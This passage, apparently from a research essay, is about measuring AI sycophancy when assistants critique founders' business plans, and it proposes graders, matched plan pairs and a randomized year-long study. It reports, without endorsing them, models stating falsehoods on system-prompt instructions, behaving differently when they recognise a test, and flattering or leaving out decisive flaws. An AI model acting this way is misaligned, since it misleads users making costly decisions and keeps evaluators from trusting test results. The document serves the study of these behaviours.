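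### What developers publish

Developers report some of their tests in *system cards*, the documents they publish with a new model. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging or dismissive. Measuring both is sensible, because a developer who tracked only sycophancy would have missed the increase in discouraging replies.

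Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes tests of hallucination and honesty under pressure, but lists none devoted to feedback on business plans. It reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. Mythos 5.1 more often followed system prompt instructions to say something false when it judged the harm to be low. That could matter to a founder who uses another company's planning tool, because that company writes the system prompt and may want its customers to feel encouraged.

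The existing feedback tests closest to this one ask for critiques of arguments and poems. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* includes both. Prompts against sycophancy lowered the score for overly positive critiques of arguments to 14% and 27%, compared with 50–64% in the other conditions. However, the percentages imply only about 22 arguments, and the results for poems were less consistent. Poems also lack checkable figures, such as a business's monthly margin, so there is no correct verdict to compare the critique with.

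A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that in 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's tools linked a choice by the model to its belief that it was being tested. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. Anthropic offers little estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, so nobody knows how much better it made the model look. Plans with rounded numbers and one obvious mistake are easy to recognise as tests. Real plans, used with their owners' consent and with typing errors and irrelevant detail left in, would be more realistic.

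### Who should grade the replies

Graders often disagree about whether a reply is flattering. Researchers usually report their level of agreement as *kappa*, which is 0 if graders agree no more than they would by chance and 1 if they agree perfectly. For example, if two graders each call half the replies flattering and agree on 80% of all replies, kappa is 0.6.

| Graders | What they judged | Kappa |
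| --- | --- | --- |
| Two of the researchers | Excess praise | 0.74 |
| Two experienced teachers | Excess praise | 0.58 |
| The teachers and the researchers | Excess praise | 0.45 |
| People with each other | Sycophancy in conversations | 0.60 |
| A model judge and people | Sycophancy in conversations | 0.75, then 0.63 on new conversations |

The first three rows come from Vennemeyer and colleagues and the others from Pulipaka and colleagues. The researchers agreed with each other more than with the teachers, probably because they had developed the definition together. The model judge did about as well as a person on new conversations, but it had a rubric with ten rules. When Vennemeyer and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as a judge without their framework, it scored 0.70 at separating excess praise from deserved praise, compared with 0.92 for their own measure and 0.5 for guessing.

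None of these graders were founders or investors judging critiques of business plans. Experienced founders know what running a kitchen is like, but their scores didn't predict success in Howell's competitions. Investors' scores did, although an investor may reject the sound twin because it serves only one city. Model judges are cheap and aren't affected by fatigue, but they may have the same fault they are meant to detect, which is why Parikh didn't use one. They also exaggerate differences. On the Social Sycophancy Scale, models rated the flattering and challenging chatbots 2.0 to 2.4 points apart, compared with 1.0 to 1.4 for people, although the people rated fewer of the conversations.

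Matched pairs make grading easier because experts can judge the plans before any assistant is tested. A few founders and investors can read each pair, and the tester can discard it if they disagree about which version is sound. The grader then only has to decide whether the reply named a particular flaw. A model judge can do this with the assistant's name hidden, and people can check a few hundred of its answers.

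The judge will still make mistakes, but they needn't change the ranking. Suppose it correctly credits 95% of the replies that name the flaw and wrongly credits 5% of those that don't. The discerning assistant's 75% and 30% would then be measured as 72.5% and 32%, giving a score of 40.5 instead of 45. Every assistant's score would shrink by a tenth, provided the judge's error rates are the same for all of them.

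### The objection that people are missing

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, argue that researchers claim to measure flattery without asking anyone whether they feel flattered. The five approaches they reviewed include assigning the user a persona, asking "are you sure?" and having another model label the replies. Only one of the studies used human graders, who judged the model's overall performance. Where researchers haven't measured human perception, Batzner and colleagues prefer a term such as "agreeableness bias".

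This criticism was fair, and some later work, including the Social Sycophancy Scale, has responded to it. The criticism applies less to matched pairs. A critique that doesn't mention that the plan depends on untested churn and acquisition figures is bad whether or not the founder feels flattered. A founder who has been skilfully flattered may even describe the flattery as honest.

Testers still need people to check whether a reply gets its point across. They can show each reply to several readers who haven't seen the plan and ask what the assistant advised about resigning. If the reply names the flaw but half the readers think it recommends resigning, it has failed, even though a grader with a checklist would pass it.

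### Why not ask founders if they liked it?

Founders' satisfaction on the day is easy to measure, but judging replies by it favors the wrong ones. Anderson and colleagues note that affirming people's views and encouraging risky actions tend to score well in short-term evaluations. In the shopping experiment described earlier, people were about equally happy with two assistants until they learned what they had bought.

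People do notice some flattery. Rehani and colleagues found that the more obsequious a chatbot seemed, the less people trusted it. But people had more trust in chatbots that seemed excited, and were more willing to use them. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, found that trust and perceived competence first rose and then fell as validation increased. A company that optimised for satisfaction might therefore remove the crudest compliments but keep an enthusiastic tone and a moderate amount of validation. The dinner-kit founder would enjoy a reply in that style too, and it could still leave out the 1,250 subscribers.

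### A study that follows founders for a year

To find out which style of critique helps, researchers would have to assign styles at random and wait for the results. They could recruit founders who have a written plan but haven't yet quit their jobs or signed a lease. Experts would first sort the plans into flawed and sound, without telling the founders or knowing which reply each founder would get.

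Hiding a decisive flaw from someone who may lose their savings would be unethical, so both groups in a study should hear about it. One group could get the assistant's ordinary reply plus a sentence that names the flaw, and the other could get a full critique that starts with the verdict and ends with a test. The study would then measure the effect of the style rather than the effect of the bad news.

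| Outcome | After 3 months | After 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision | Have they resigned, signed a lease or tested the idea? | Is the business open, changed or closed? |
| Money lost | Savings spent, minus what the business paid back | The same, plus salary given up |
| Revenue | Sales according to bank records | The same |
| Regret | "Would you make the same decision again?" | The same question |

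Researchers should choose one main outcome in advance, because with eight measurements one may well look impressive by luck. A good choice is the share of founders with flawed plans who resign or sign a lease within three months without having tested the idea. The number of founders needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the shares expected in the two groups. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a nonexistent difference to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of finding a real one. If the ordinary reply leads to 40% and the full critique to 30%, n is 353. With two groups and a fifth of the founders dropping out, the researchers would need to recruit about 880.

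A ten-point difference is probably too optimistic. Telling founders their rank in Howell's competitions widened the gap between weak and strong ventures by less than nine points, and how a flaw is reported should matter less than whether the founder hears about it at all. If the true difference is five points, from 40% to 35%, each group needs 1,467 founders and the study has to recruit about 3,700. Only a large assistant provider or a group of start-up programmes could easily find that many founders with flawed plans.

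The study also needs founders with sound plans. If the full critique stops some of them from starting good businesses, the harm could outweigh the money it saves others, and an average across all founders would hide it. Researchers can't detect this harm by measuring regret, because people who drop a good plan never learn how it would have done. They can instead compare how many founders with sound plans in each group are in business after a year, and what they earn.

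Researchers should also ask all participants what other advice they received. A founder who dislikes the critique can paste the plan into a different assistant. If many do, the two groups will end up with similar advice, and the study will underestimate the effect of style.
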